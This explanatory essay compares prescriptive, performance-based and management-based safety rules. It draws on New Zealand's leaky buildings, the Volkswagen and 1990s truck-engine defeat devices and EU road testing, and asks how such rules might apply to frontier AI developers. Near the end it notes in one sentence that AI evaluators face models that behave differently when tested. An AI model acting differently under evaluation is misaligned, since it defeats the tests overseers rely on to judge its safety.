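# Performance-Based and Prescriptive Safety Regulation: How Lighter Rules Are Earned, Withdrawn After Failures, and Might Apply to Frontier AI

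## What a safety rule can require: steps, plans or results

Safety regulations are binding government rules meant to keep industry from injuring people or damaging their surroundings. A prescriptive rule names the steps, equipment or procedures a firm must use, such as a particular type of valve. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on a factory's emissions, and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. Many regulators ease their demands on firms that have shown good results, and some restore those demands after an accident. Lawmakers now face the same choices over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

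Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace the idea of requiring a result back at least to Hammurabi's Code, the Babylonian laws of nearly four thousand years ago. Under the Code, a builder was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner, but the Code did not specify how to build the foundations or beams.

Regulators and scholars have sorted rules under dozens of labels, many of which overlap. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reduced the labels to two distinctions. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, adopted his scheme in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries.

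### Two distinctions and four kinds of rule

A rule can specify means or ends. A means rule requires a firm to take or avoid an action, such as putting up a warning sign or inspecting a pipe at set intervals. An ends rule requires a firm to reach or avoid an outcome. For example, a building code can require that everyone be able to escape within a fixed time, but let the architect decide where the stairs go.

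The other distinction is between micro rules, which address one contributor to a problem, and macro rules, which address the problem itself. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) illustrates both with rules from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. To reduce road deaths, the agency issues hundreds of separate standards for features such as lighting, braking and stability, each addressing one cause of crashes or injuries. To reduce fuel use, it sets an average fuel economy that each automaker's fleet must reach and leaves vehicle weight, engine size and aerodynamics to the automaker.

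Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of rule. Suppose a regulator wants a firm to keep an industrial solvent from escaping its storage tank. The table shows that requirement in all four forms, with invented figures.

| Kind of rule | Place in the scheme | The tank requirement | What breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Micro, means | Build the tank from steel at least 8 mm thick and replace the valve seals every two years. | Thinner steel, or a late seal change |
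| Performance-based | Micro, ends | A full, closed tank must lose no more than one litre in a 24-hour test. | A loss of more than one litre in the test |
| Management-based | Macro, means | Study every way in which solvent could escape, write a plan to prevent it, train staff, follow the plan and revise it every three years. | A missing or careless study, or a plan that staff ignore |
| General duty or liability | Macro, ends | Keep the site free of solvent releases, and pay for the damage if one happens. | A release, whatever its cause |

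These rules can give different results in unusual cases. Suppose one firm builds its tank from a new composite that never leaks. The tank passes the 24-hour test but breaks the prescriptive rule, which requires steel. Suppose a second firm uses the right steel and fresh seals, but a forklift dents the outlet pipe and solvent drips out overnight. The second firm has obeyed the prescriptive rule, and probably the performance-based rule too if the last test came before the accident. Its compliance with the management-based rule depends on whether its study considered vehicles moving near the pipe. It has breached the general duty because solvent escaped.

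Lawmakers use all four kinds. Lew (2000), in *Guidelines to Standardize Measures of Costs and Benefits*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, gives two performance-based examples: limits on vehicle exhaust in grams per mile, and a maximum force on a car's occupants in a crash. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, described management-based rules as requiring firms to plan toward a public goal while leaving them flexibility over how to reach it. One such rule, used in many countries, requires food processors to identify the hazards in their own production lines and write plans to control them. A requirement for a safety case, in which an operator must argue in writing that its installation is acceptably safe, is also management-based. The standard example of a general duty is in the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep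 workplaces free of recognized hazards that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. The words "likely to cause" let an inspector act before anyone gets hurt, whereas liability for damage applies only after the damage has occurred.

The micro and macro labels work well enough for most purposes, but they depend on what a regulator takes the ultimate problem to be. A rule against releasing solvent into the river is a macro rule if the problem is solvent in the river. If the problem is illness among people who drink from the river, the rule starts to look like a micro rule, because a release is only one step toward the illness.

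"Performance-based" is the most troublesome label because many officials also use it for management-based rules. The National Academies list it under both kinds in their table of common names, but they explain why the second use is misleading. A management-based rule tells a firm how to manage itself and accepts no substitute, so in ordinary language it is prescriptive. A firm whose tank never leaks, for example, still breaks the rule if it has no written plan. When an official announces that an industry has moved to performance-based regulation, firms may have to meet a measured target, or they may have to write plans. An outsider can check very different things in the two cases. Prescriptive and management-based rules are both process rules, meaning rules about how a firm works, and only performance-based rules and the general duty concern results.

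### Where the lines blur

In 1981 Patricia Wood was riding in the front of a 1976 Chevrolet Blazer when it left the road and hit a tree, leaving her quadriplegic. She sued General Motors, arguing that the car should have had air bags. A federal safety standard gave manufacturers of such vehicles three options for protecting people in the front seats. Two relied wholly or partly on devices that work without the passenger's help, such as air bags. The third, which General Motors had chosen, was lap and shoulder belts with a warning system. In *Wood v. General Motors Corp.* (1988), a majority of the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the standard ruled out her claim.

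Writers on regulation still quote the court's remark that performance and design standards are distinct in theory, but "in practice the line is not so clear". A rule that a driver must be able to see in the dark is not very different from a rule that a car must have lights. The standard in Wood's case was similarly hard to classify. The First Circuit noted that the statute authorized performance standards, yet the third option named the equipment.

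A rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark and a rule that cars must have lights produce the same car until a cheaper method than lamps is available. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) concedes that the two rules can have the same result, but answers that this objection "perhaps exhibits a lack of imagination". Infrared equipment might one day cost less than lamps, and an automaker could then use it under the first rule but would still have to fit lamps under the second.

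If only one method currently works, requiring a result gives a firm no more flexibility than requiring that method, as Cary Coglianese notes in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2019), a set of slides on the National Academies report. The US Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' draft rules, considers it "misleading and inappropriate" to call a rule a performance standard if current methods leave "only one feasible way to meet it", according to *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* by Lori Bennear and Coglianese in The Regulatory Review. Agencies have had a motive to stretch the label, because a 1993 presidential order told them to specify performance objectives wherever feasible.

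If only one brand of seal can keep the tank's loss under a litre, the firm buys that seal whichever rule applies, so the budget office is right about the firm's position today. Montgomery and colleagues are right that this could change. Once a rival brings out a second seal that meets the limit, the performance-based rule is worth something to the firm because it can choose between them. The value of that possibility depends on how fast the technology moves, and in a slow industry it may be very small.

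A performance standard can also be too vague to enforce. In the same paper, one author recalls often hearing at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." That rule leaves firms completely free, but no inspector could enforce it. Montgomery and colleagues, following Hemenway, say a working performance standard needs a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test to compare the firm with the criterion. "Be safe" has only the requirement. The tank rule adds a criterion (one litre) and a test (24 hours, full and closed). Each addition makes the rule easier to enforce but leaves the firm less freedom. The same paper quotes Coglianese on engine emissions, where the US Environmental Protection Agency set a result and then, over decades, specified the testing in such detail that manufacturers now employ teams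 of engineers to understand it.

Rules that require a result can still work very differently. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) describes several ways in which they vary, and the tank can illustrate two of them. The regulator might measure the loss from the real tank or accept a computer model's prediction of it. The regulator might also have to prove that the tank leaks, or the firm might have to prove that it is tight. This burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is poor, and it matters most for accidents so rare that good evidence is hardly ever available.

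Regulatory regimes usually combine these kinds of rule. The National Academies committee compared pipeline regulation in the United States and Canada, and offshore oil and gas regulation in the United States and the North Sea. According to Coglianese, regulators in all of these cases used all four kinds of rule, including prescriptive ones. The North Sea regimes also have about as dense a body of rules as the American one, although the emphasis differs. Calling a regime performance-based therefore describes the kind of rule it leans toward.

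### A result as the rule, and a result as the reason for a lighter rule

People also use "performance-based" for arrangements that have little to do with how a regulator words a rule. Three of these need separating, and the tank example can illustrate them too.

The one-litre limit requires a particular result. It applies to every firm from the first day, whether the firm has a good record, a bad record or none.

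Relief depends on a firm's record. Suppose a regulator requires new seals every two years, then allows a firm with ten leak-free years to change them every four. The firm's results earned it the longer interval, but the rule is still prescriptive because it specifies the step and the interval. Relief can apply to any kind of process rule, and a performance-based rule can exist without relief.

Lighter rules for small or low-risk firms depend on a firm's characteristics, regardless of its past conduct. A regulator might exempt every tank under 500 litres, including one that leaked last month. AI laws that apply only to developers above a threshold of computing power or revenue also sort firms this way.

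Lew kept part of this separation by listing performance-based standards and different requirements for different segments of the regulated population as separate alternatives for agencies to consider. The list has no entry for requirements that lighten as a firm's record improves. Coglianese comes closer in *Rule Design* (2024), where he writes that some firms, often because of their size, may need a regulator to tell them exactly what to do, while others may have the capacity or the "well-earned trust" to act responsibly under flexible rules. But a firm may have the capacity without having earned the trust, as when a large company has an excellent risk department and a poor safety record. Exemptions based on size favour small firms, whereas Coglianese suggests flexible rules for large firms and more prescriptive ones for small firms that need direction.

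Whether lighter rules tighten after a failure depends on why they were light. If a regulator granted relief because of a clean record, a spill is a reason to withdraw it. An exemption based on size, such as one for a 400-litre tank, survives a spill unless lawmakers have written an exception, because the tank's volume hasn't changed.

### Relief, triggers, tightening and precursors

Relief is a lighter requirement or inspection schedule that a regulator grants because of demonstrated results. For example, a regulator might inspect a firm's tanks every three years instead of every year after six clean years. A waiver granted because 8 mm steel is out of stock is not relief, since the firm's results played no part.

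A trigger is an event or measurement, named in advance, that ends relief or adds requirements. For example, when the regulator grants the three-yearly schedule, it might specify that any leak of more than ten litres cancels that schedule.

Tightening is the return of heavier requirements or inspection after relief. For the tank, it means the inspector comes every year again. Officials can also tighten without a trigger if they decide after an accident that they have trusted a firm too much. The FAA did this in 2019, when it stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. The difference matters to the firm, which can plan around a trigger, and to the public, because without a trigger officials may decide to do nothing.

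A precursor is a minor failure or near miss that shows the risk of a serious one. A damp patch under the tank's valve, which a worker wipes up before any solvent reaches the drain, is a precursor. Regulators can use precursors as triggers so that the rules tighten before a disaster. But the firm's own staff usually find the damp patch, and they may have to report it even though the firm would then lose its relief.

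Regulators who grant relief assume that a firm with a good record will stay safe under lighter rules. A serious failure shows that the assumption was wrong for at least one firm. Do regulators then tighten the rules, how quickly, and do they later relax them again? Could frontier AI developers also earn lighter process rules by showing verified safety results? That depends on whether anyone can write an equivalent of the tank's 24-hour test for an AI model, and on how long a record a regulator should want to see before trusting the result.

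## Choosing between prescribed steps and required results

Coglianese and Lazer begin their analysis with the point that a regulator with perfect information could make any kind of rule work. If research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing, officials could prescribe the right steps for every firm and revise them whenever technology changed, set the right limit on harm, or easily judge every firm's plan. In reality, officials must pay for that work, and firms usually know more about their own risks than officials do. Firms also have little reason to share what they know, or to pay for safety that mainly benefits other people.

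Coglianese and Lazer base the choice on how much it costs the government to measure the harm and how alike the firms are. When measuring is cheap, they favour a required result, because each firm can look for its own cheapest way to achieve it. When firms use similar equipment that changes slowly, officials can find one good method and prescribe it. When measuring is expensive and the firms differ, officials can neither check the result nor prescribe steps that suit every firm, so Coglianese and Lazer recommend requiring firms to make their own plans.

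Neither question covers how bad a failure could be. A firm that chooses its own method may choose one that does not work, so the choice between prescribed steps and required results should also depend on whether the public can survive that mistake and whether anyone can correct it.

### Where a required result works

A required result works well for limiting mercury from American power plants. The US Environmental Protection Agency limits the pounds of mercury a plant may emit per unit of energy it produces, and each plant chooses its own mix of equipment and operating methods to meet the limit. According to the National Academies committee, scientists understand the harm well, power plants emit a major share of the mercury, and instruments can measure it in the flue gas. Regulators do not have to measure every emission directly, since they can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions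 from the fuel it burns.

Meat is a harder case. Since 1997 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to plan against contamination, and it uses tests for bacteria to check whether the plans work. Peter May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, compared the tests for Salmonella and E. coli. Government inspectors and laboratories sampled and tested for Salmonella, and the standard was enforceable. Plant staff ran the E. coli tests, and the limits were not enforceable because researchers had not yet gathered the data to support a standard. Laboratories could test for both bacteria, but the department knew enough to require a result for only one. Even then, litigants disputed whether the tests were reliable and whether a failed test indicated a threat to health.

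Required results are most useful where firms differ. American pipeline operators range from transcontinental networks to small local gas utilities, and their pipes vary in steel, thickness and manufacture. Too much pressure can split any of these pipes at the seam. The federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, set a formula for the highest safe pressure rather than specifying one kind of pipe for everybody, so an operator that wants more capacity can choose a stronger pipe.

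A regulator who requires the wrong result needs time to notice and correct the mistake. US officials once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults could not open them either, and some who did left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) recounts that years passed before regulators wrote a standard that covered both children and adults. Poisonings happen one household at a time, so officials could learn from the early ones.

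An accident at a nuclear plant can do its damage all at once, and a few years without one are weak evidence that none is coming. Some scholars therefore argue that regulators will always need prescriptive rules as a backstop for activities that could cause widespread, catastrophic harm, according to *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a review for the British government.

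A required result can also force officials to say how much harm they will accept, which they dislike doing. In a survey that May cites, only 20 percent of the officials who help write building codes were comfortable naming an acceptable loss of life.

### Where prescribed steps work

Engineers have long known how to prevent corrosion in buried steel pipe by running a low-voltage current through the metal. The method works in a wide range of conditions, and the American and Canadian pipeline regulators both require it. A performance-based rule would let operators choose other methods, but few of them could use that freedom.

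Prescribed steps are also easy to check. The US offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 oil and gas facilities. They make over 20,000 inspections a year, roughly 160 per inspector, and often visit several facilities in a day with a standard checklist. Smaller gas pipeline operators tend to like prescriptive rules because they have few engineers, and a rule that specifies a valve saves them from working out which one to buy.

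The main drawback of prescriptive rules is that they become outdated. In the United States, an agency must usually amend its regulation before it can require the latest version of an industry standard, which can take years. An equivalency clause can help by letting a firm use another method if it works as well as the required one. But someone then has to judge each request, and inspectors can no longer use the same checklist at every site. If there are enough requests, the regulator needs the technical judgement that the prescriptive rule was meant to make unnecessary.

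Decker reports that a presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, concluded that the regulatory system had created "rule-following automatons" and that training had neglected the principles of reactor safety. This finding weighs against the argument that catastrophic hazards need prescriptive rules, but they can both be right. Prescribed steps guard against failures that engineers already understand, and a regulator would be foolish to drop them at a nuclear plant. They are little help to an operator facing a combination of faults that the rule-writers never imagined.

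### Where a plan works

Offshore platforms have most of these difficulties. Fires, explosions and capsizings can arise when equipment, crews and contractors interact in ways peculiar to one platform, so officials cannot list the right precautions in advance. Measuring results does not solve the problem, because the results officials can count are mostly poor indicators of the risk of a major accident. The committee notes that a company can reduce injuries from drilling, maintenance and helicopter flights with little effect on the risk of an explosion. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore requires each operator to submit a safety case, and the American regulator requires a safety management system.

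Both countries kept their prescriptive rules as a base. American rules to stop farmers and builders from rupturing buried pipelines are layered in the same way, on a smaller scale. Every pipeline operator must take part in a system that lets people call before they dig, because such systems reliably prevent damage. Each operator must also write its own damage prevention programme, because the remaining risk depends on whether the pipe runs under a field or a suburb.

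Rules that require plans demand more of both firms and regulators than other kinds of rule do. When the US pipeline regulator extended its planning requirements to local gas distribution, many of the hundreds of small utilities newly covered complained that they lacked the staff. The agency then worked with small operators to develop a computer program that helps them comply. The program was a sensible response, but the need for it weakens the case for requiring plans from small utilities. The argument for plans is that a firm knows its own risks better than the government does, and a utility that needs a government-backed program to write its plan may not know much more than the regulator.

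The regulator needs expert staff as well. The British and Norwegian offshore regulators employ relatively large workforces to oversee fewer than 500 facilities, and British officials may spend days on a platform talking to workers and managers. Canada's pipeline regulator reported that a single audit of an operator's management system could take nearly a year. The American offshore regulator struggled to hire and train auditors, so it made operators pay for independent ones. The regulator must still be able to judge whether those auditors are competent.

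Without that checking, a plan can become mere paperwork, a practice some people offshore call "pencil-whipping". May describes a ground beef plant, owned by the large American food company ConAgra, that was under the planning rules throughout but had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002. Federal inspectors failed to act against it. ConAgra eventually recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak.

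### How good the evidence is

Most arguments for choosing one kind of rule over the other rest on reasoning and selected cases. Coglianese concluded in his 2017 article that the reasons for preferring performance-based regulation "remain largely theoretical and conjectural". A 2018 National Academies report, Transportation Research Board Special Report 324, found that claims about the merits of every kind of rule are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking.

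The committee's case studies of pipelines and offshore oil and gas are good evidence of how regulators combine rules and what staff they need. They cannot show which rules prevent more disasters, because disasters are rare and the countries differ in many ways besides their rules.

The best statistical evidence concerns laws that require companies to plan. During the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws requiring manufacturers to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants across the country and compared those under the laws with the rest. Plants under the laws had larger falls in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector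 Environmental Performance*, cite an earlier presentation of the research, which found that plants under the laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants did.

The committee, citing Bennear's study among others, warns that the gains from planning rules can be hard to sustain because planning becomes a paper exercise for at least some firms. Managers find the easy savings first, so later yearly reviews yield less.

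Another reason for caution is that states chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways that also reduced pollution. The figures also come from plants' own reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on similar programmes, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them.

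The largest problem is that the evidence comes from plants that were already reporting their releases by weight, which let Bennear measure the effect of the laws. Regulators rely on plans most heavily where nobody can measure the result, as with explosions on oil platforms. A planning rule that reduces chemical waste may be more or less effective against rare accidents, and her study does not show which.

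Coglianese and Nash also report weaker results when customers or government programmes pushed firms to manage pollution better. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, managers whose customers had demanded a formal management system reported gains in energy use, recycling and spills, but no significant difference on other measures. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998, but many of the improvements they reported had happened before it started. Coglianese and Nash concluded that such strategies deserve wider use but are too unreliable to be the main means of environmental protection.

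### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand tried regulating its whole building industry by required results, and May has written the main analysis of what followed. A 1986 review found that the country's building controls were inefficient and costly and left little room for cheaper methods. Parliament responded with the Building Act 1991, which set broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety and preventing the spread of fire, and left the methods to builders. A new government agency, the Building Industry Authority, worked out how to verify compliance and published optional acceptable solutions that builders could follow.

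The Act also changed who did the checking. Local councils kept overall responsibility, but an owner could hire a private certifier of their choice, and the council then had to accept the certifier's decision. The Act did not require anyone to inspect a building during construction, which May contrasts with practice in many other places. It also gave owners no specific legal protection against defects.

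Builders used the new freedom, especially around Auckland, to put up apartment blocks and expensive houses with continuous panels or synthetic stucco on the outside walls. Water got behind the cladding and could not easily dry out. Many of the frames were untreated timber, which the rules then permitted and which rots when it stays wet.

The first signs of the problem appeared in the mid-1990s, but it became a national crisis only in 2002 and 2003, when the New Zealand Herald ran about two dozen articles on it. Reports at the time suggested that it affected up to 18,000 homes and many apartment blocks. The official review, the Hunn Report, called for urgent action without waiting for a count.

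Several large building firms in the Auckland area went into receivership because of the repair costs they expected. Insurers stopped covering private certifiers, and many certifiers went out of business because they could not legally work without insurance. Homeowners sued the councils, and one council settled out of court for a substantial sum. The government set up a service to mediate claims.

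The required result was weak. The Hunn Report found that the code included no objective for providing shelter and too little about keeping out moisture. The authorities had not approved any methods for making a building weathertight. The National Academies committee, citing May's earlier work, attributes the failure to standards so vague that regulators could not ensure performance.

May himself puts more weight on the checking. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble with cladding despite more prescriptive codes, but they responded differently. Vancouver banned the method until Canada had updated its code, and American owners sued the manufacturers while officials revised the model code. In New Zealand, private certifiers were poorly trained, and neither they nor the councils could judge unfamiliar cladding. Developers could choose a lenient council or a private certifier,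 and approval standards fell. May thinks the leaks would probably have happened under the old rules too, but that officials would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis.

He acknowledges that he cannot prove this, and Vancouver differs from Auckland in more than its building code. But the argument is persuasive. With a clearer required result, certifiers would have known what to look for, but the Act did not require anyone to inspect the frame before the cladding covered it. After that, a leak could stay hidden for years. Liability was a poor substitute for inspection because it took effect only after the walls had rotted, and by then some of the builders and certifiers who should have paid were out of business.

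In a test for choosing between kinds of rule, published in 1999 and quoted by Decker, the New Zealand government favoured performance-based standards where officials can measure the outcome and where innovation is likely to matter. The building industry had plenty of innovation, but when a certifier approved a house, nobody could measure how its walls would stand up to ten years of rain.

Both official inquiries still supported performance-based regulation over a return to the old prescriptive code. Parliament replaced the 1991 law with the Building Act 2004, which still set required results but tightened controls on the people who carry out and approve building work.

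## Writing a test that measures the result

When regulators cannot check a result directly, as with New Zealand's walls, they usually write a test to stand in for it, which the firm must pass. But a test can miss part of the problem. The solvent tank passes its 24-hour test even if it leaks whenever a truck is filling it, because the test covers only a full, closed tank.

### Choices in designing a test

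A regulator has to decide what to measure. Coglianese notes that performance-based rules differ, among other ways, in how far the required outcome is from the regulatory goal. For car exhaust the goal is cleaner air and better health, and a monitor on a city street measures something closer to that goal than an instrument on an exhaust pipe does. But the street monitor cannot show whose cars caused the pollution, so regulators limit the grams of pollutant that each model emits per mile or kilometre. They must also decide whether to average the results. Averaging over many driving conditions keeps one odd reading from failing a good engine, but it also lets a firm offset high emissions in one condition with low emissions in another.

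American car makers run many of the emissions tests themselves and send the results to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of them. This lets the agency concentrate its staff on suspicious models. But an agency that cannot repeat a test has to rely on the firm's result, and *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) advises governments to build their own testing capacity, free from industry influence.

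If the regulator publishes the test, every firm faces the same conditions, and engineers can find out before production whether a design complies. The results are also easier to defend in court. In the early years of American enforcement, manufacturers could easily discredit the agencies' data, so the agencies standardized their testing protocols. But a firm that knows the test can design for the test alone. Surprise tests prevent that, although a firm can fairly complain if it fails under unannounced conditions. One compromise is to publish the limit and the range of conditions but keep the exact conditions of each test secret.

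The regulator must also choose how closely the test should resemble ordinary use. In a laboratory, technicians drive the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. They follow a fixed pattern of speeds, so they can repeat the run and compare one car with another. A road test includes the hills, traffic and weather that drivers meet, but two runs rarely match.

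Checking cars in use matters because a car that passes when new can deteriorate. American manufacturers typically certify new models at a third to a half of the legal limit to leave room for wear. Chrysler had to recall cars in 1978 after state inspection data showed that cars in use could perform very differently from prototypes. Field checks are expensive because the agency has to recruit cars from their owners, lend the owners substitutes and pay for maintenance. California started more cheaply by renting cars and letting its staff drive them home overnight.

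### How Volkswagen passed

The American limit on nitrogen oxides, exhaust gases that help form ozone, became much stricter for cars of model year 2007. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, but its supervisors realised they could not design an engine that both met the limit and attracted enough buyers. The company admitted this in a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice when it pleaded guilty in 2017.

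Volkswagen engineers knew that regulators would test the cars on a dynamometer with a published pattern of speeds, so in 2006 they wrote software to detect that pattern. The cars met the limit during the test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls, and nitrogen oxides sometimes reached 35 times the limit. Some engineers objected that autumn, but a supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught.

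Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with a larger engine. The engine cleaned its exhaust by injecting a mix of urea and water, and the software injected less of it on the road than in tests. This allowed a smaller fluid tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services.

In 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail in some customers' cars. The engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust. They changed the software so that the car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they also had the software check whether the steering wheel was turning, since it stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the change during maintenance in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

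Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap while testing diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. The ICCT wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low nitrogen oxide emissions, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university's team. The award was about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California, and took one on to Washington State. California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board, also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The results below are from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). Cars A and B were Volkswagens.

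| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Under half the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on mountain roads | No run |

An engine normally emits more nitrogen oxides when cold. The road tests began with warm engines, so cars A and B should have had an advantage over the laboratory run, which included a cold start. Thompson and colleagues cautioned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars, but their results prompted the Californian regulator to investigate.

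The regulator ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than a year the company blamed driving patterns and technical problems and offered fixes that did not address the cause. It responded similarly to questions about the larger engine. In January 2015 the regulator refused to approve the next year's model until Audi confirmed that the car did not have the same problem. Audi did so on 24 March, and the regulator approved the model the next day.

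American regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 cars. On 19 August 2015 an employee, against his superiors' instructions, told the Californian regulator that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception on 3 September. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists about 590,000 affected cars in the United States, emissions up to 40 times the standard, and a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, wrote that the software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

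### The truck engines of the 1990s

American regulators had already seen this kind of evasion. In the 1990s the EPA tested heavy truck engines in a laboratory at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results (*What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, The Regulatory Review, 2015). The engines passed, but after some time on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive, which raised emissions. According to the EPA, seven companies sold 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted up to three times the permitted nitrogen oxides. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties, and the EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement* puts their total cost at more than $1 billion.

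In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash estimate the excess emissions at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The essay summarises their longer history, *The Law of the Test* (2017), which argues that performance-based regulation "facilitates, if not invites" firms' passing the test while defeating its purpose. They also think the EPA could readily have anticipated Volkswagen's deception.

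Three American cases reviewed by He and Jin support them. The cases involved General Motors in 1995, the truck engines in 1998 and Volkswagen in 2015. All three concerned defeat devices, the legal term for equipment or software that weakens emission controls in normal driving. Each time, research testing outside the normal approval process exposed the problem. After 1998 the EPA added portable road tests and an on-road emissions limit for trucks, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* gives as 1.5 times an engine's certified level. A consent decree posted by the EPA (2013) also required companies to meet the limits of both a European laboratory test and the American one.

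For cars, the EPA relied more on manufacturers to test vehicles already in use. That programme did not expose Volkswagen, and software that detects a standard test works as well on a used car as on a new one. Collecting road data is also useless if nobody examines it. After the scandal, the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility complained that the EPA was gathering such data from diesel vehicles without using it to monitor emissions.

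### Europe takes the test onto the road

European officials knew about the gap before the scandal. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up a working group on road testing in January 2011. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, and nearly all the suppliers of its European data belonged to that group. The Commission's analysis found that European cars had become much cleaner in general, but that diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions had not fallen.

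After the scandal, the European Commission set binding road limits in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016). It multiplied the laboratory limit for diesel cars, 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, by a conformity factor that sets how far a car may exceed that limit on the road. The first factor was 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams. A second step would lower the road limit to 80 milligrams plus a margin for the uncertainty of portable instruments.

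The margin is reasonable because road results vary. On the long highway drive, car B averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre with a standard deviation of 0.21. The factor of 2.1 is harder to defend on measurement grounds, and the Commission justified it as giving manufacturers time to adapt. The campaign group Transport & Environment called it a relaxation of the limits.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to change the limits in this way, and the Commission responded by proposing the same factors as ordinary legislation, according to EU Monitor. In 2022 the EU's highest court set the ruling aside because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022). The court did not decide whether the factors were lawful.

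Each fix made the rules longer. Officials worried that very aggressive or very gentle driving could decide a test's result, so the 2016 regulation limited how testers may drive. Cold engines pollute city air in winter, so the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154* (2017) added cold starts, instructions for preparing the car beforehand and some tests with a warm engine. Another regulation, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), extended the road checks to cars already in service. Most of these rules govern how the tester runs the test and leave manufacturers free to choose their technology. But manufacturers have to design for all of them, and a small firm may find that as burdensome as a list of required parts.

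### Cheating, optimising and missing the danger

A firm can cheat by building a product that detects the test and behaves differently during it. Testers can suspect this in a car if the result changes a lot when they alter something that should not affect the engine, such as by turning the steering wheel or driving the same speeds in a different order. He and Jin therefore recommend altered laboratory cycles, together with road tests and inspection of the car's diagnostic system. AI evaluators face a similar problem with models that behave differently when tested.

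In honest optimisation, a firm builds a product that works the same way everywhere but performs best in the conditions the test covers. The product does not detect the test, so turning the steering wheel makes no difference, but the results get worse as the driving moves further from the test. Car C may be an example, since it had trouble only on mountain roads, but we cannot be sure from one car that had no laboratory run. A gap between test and road results that grows across a whole industry also suggests optimisation. ICCT's *Real-world exhaust emissions from modern diesel cars* (2014) reported that European cars' everyday carbon dioxide emissions averaged 38 percent above the official figures in 2013, though cheating by several firms could also have widened the gap.

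A test can also omit the danger. The first American air bag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed put children and smaller adults at additional risk, as The Regulatory Review recounts. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a similar gap in the federal truck test. When a truck idles or carries little load, its exhaust controls can cool below the roughly 200°C they need, and emissions rise sharply, but the test did not include those conditions. Retesting cannot reveal such a gap, because every run leaves out the same conditions. The regulator has to compare test results with accident records or air monitors to see whether products pass while injuries or pollution stay high, and by then some people will usually have been hurt.

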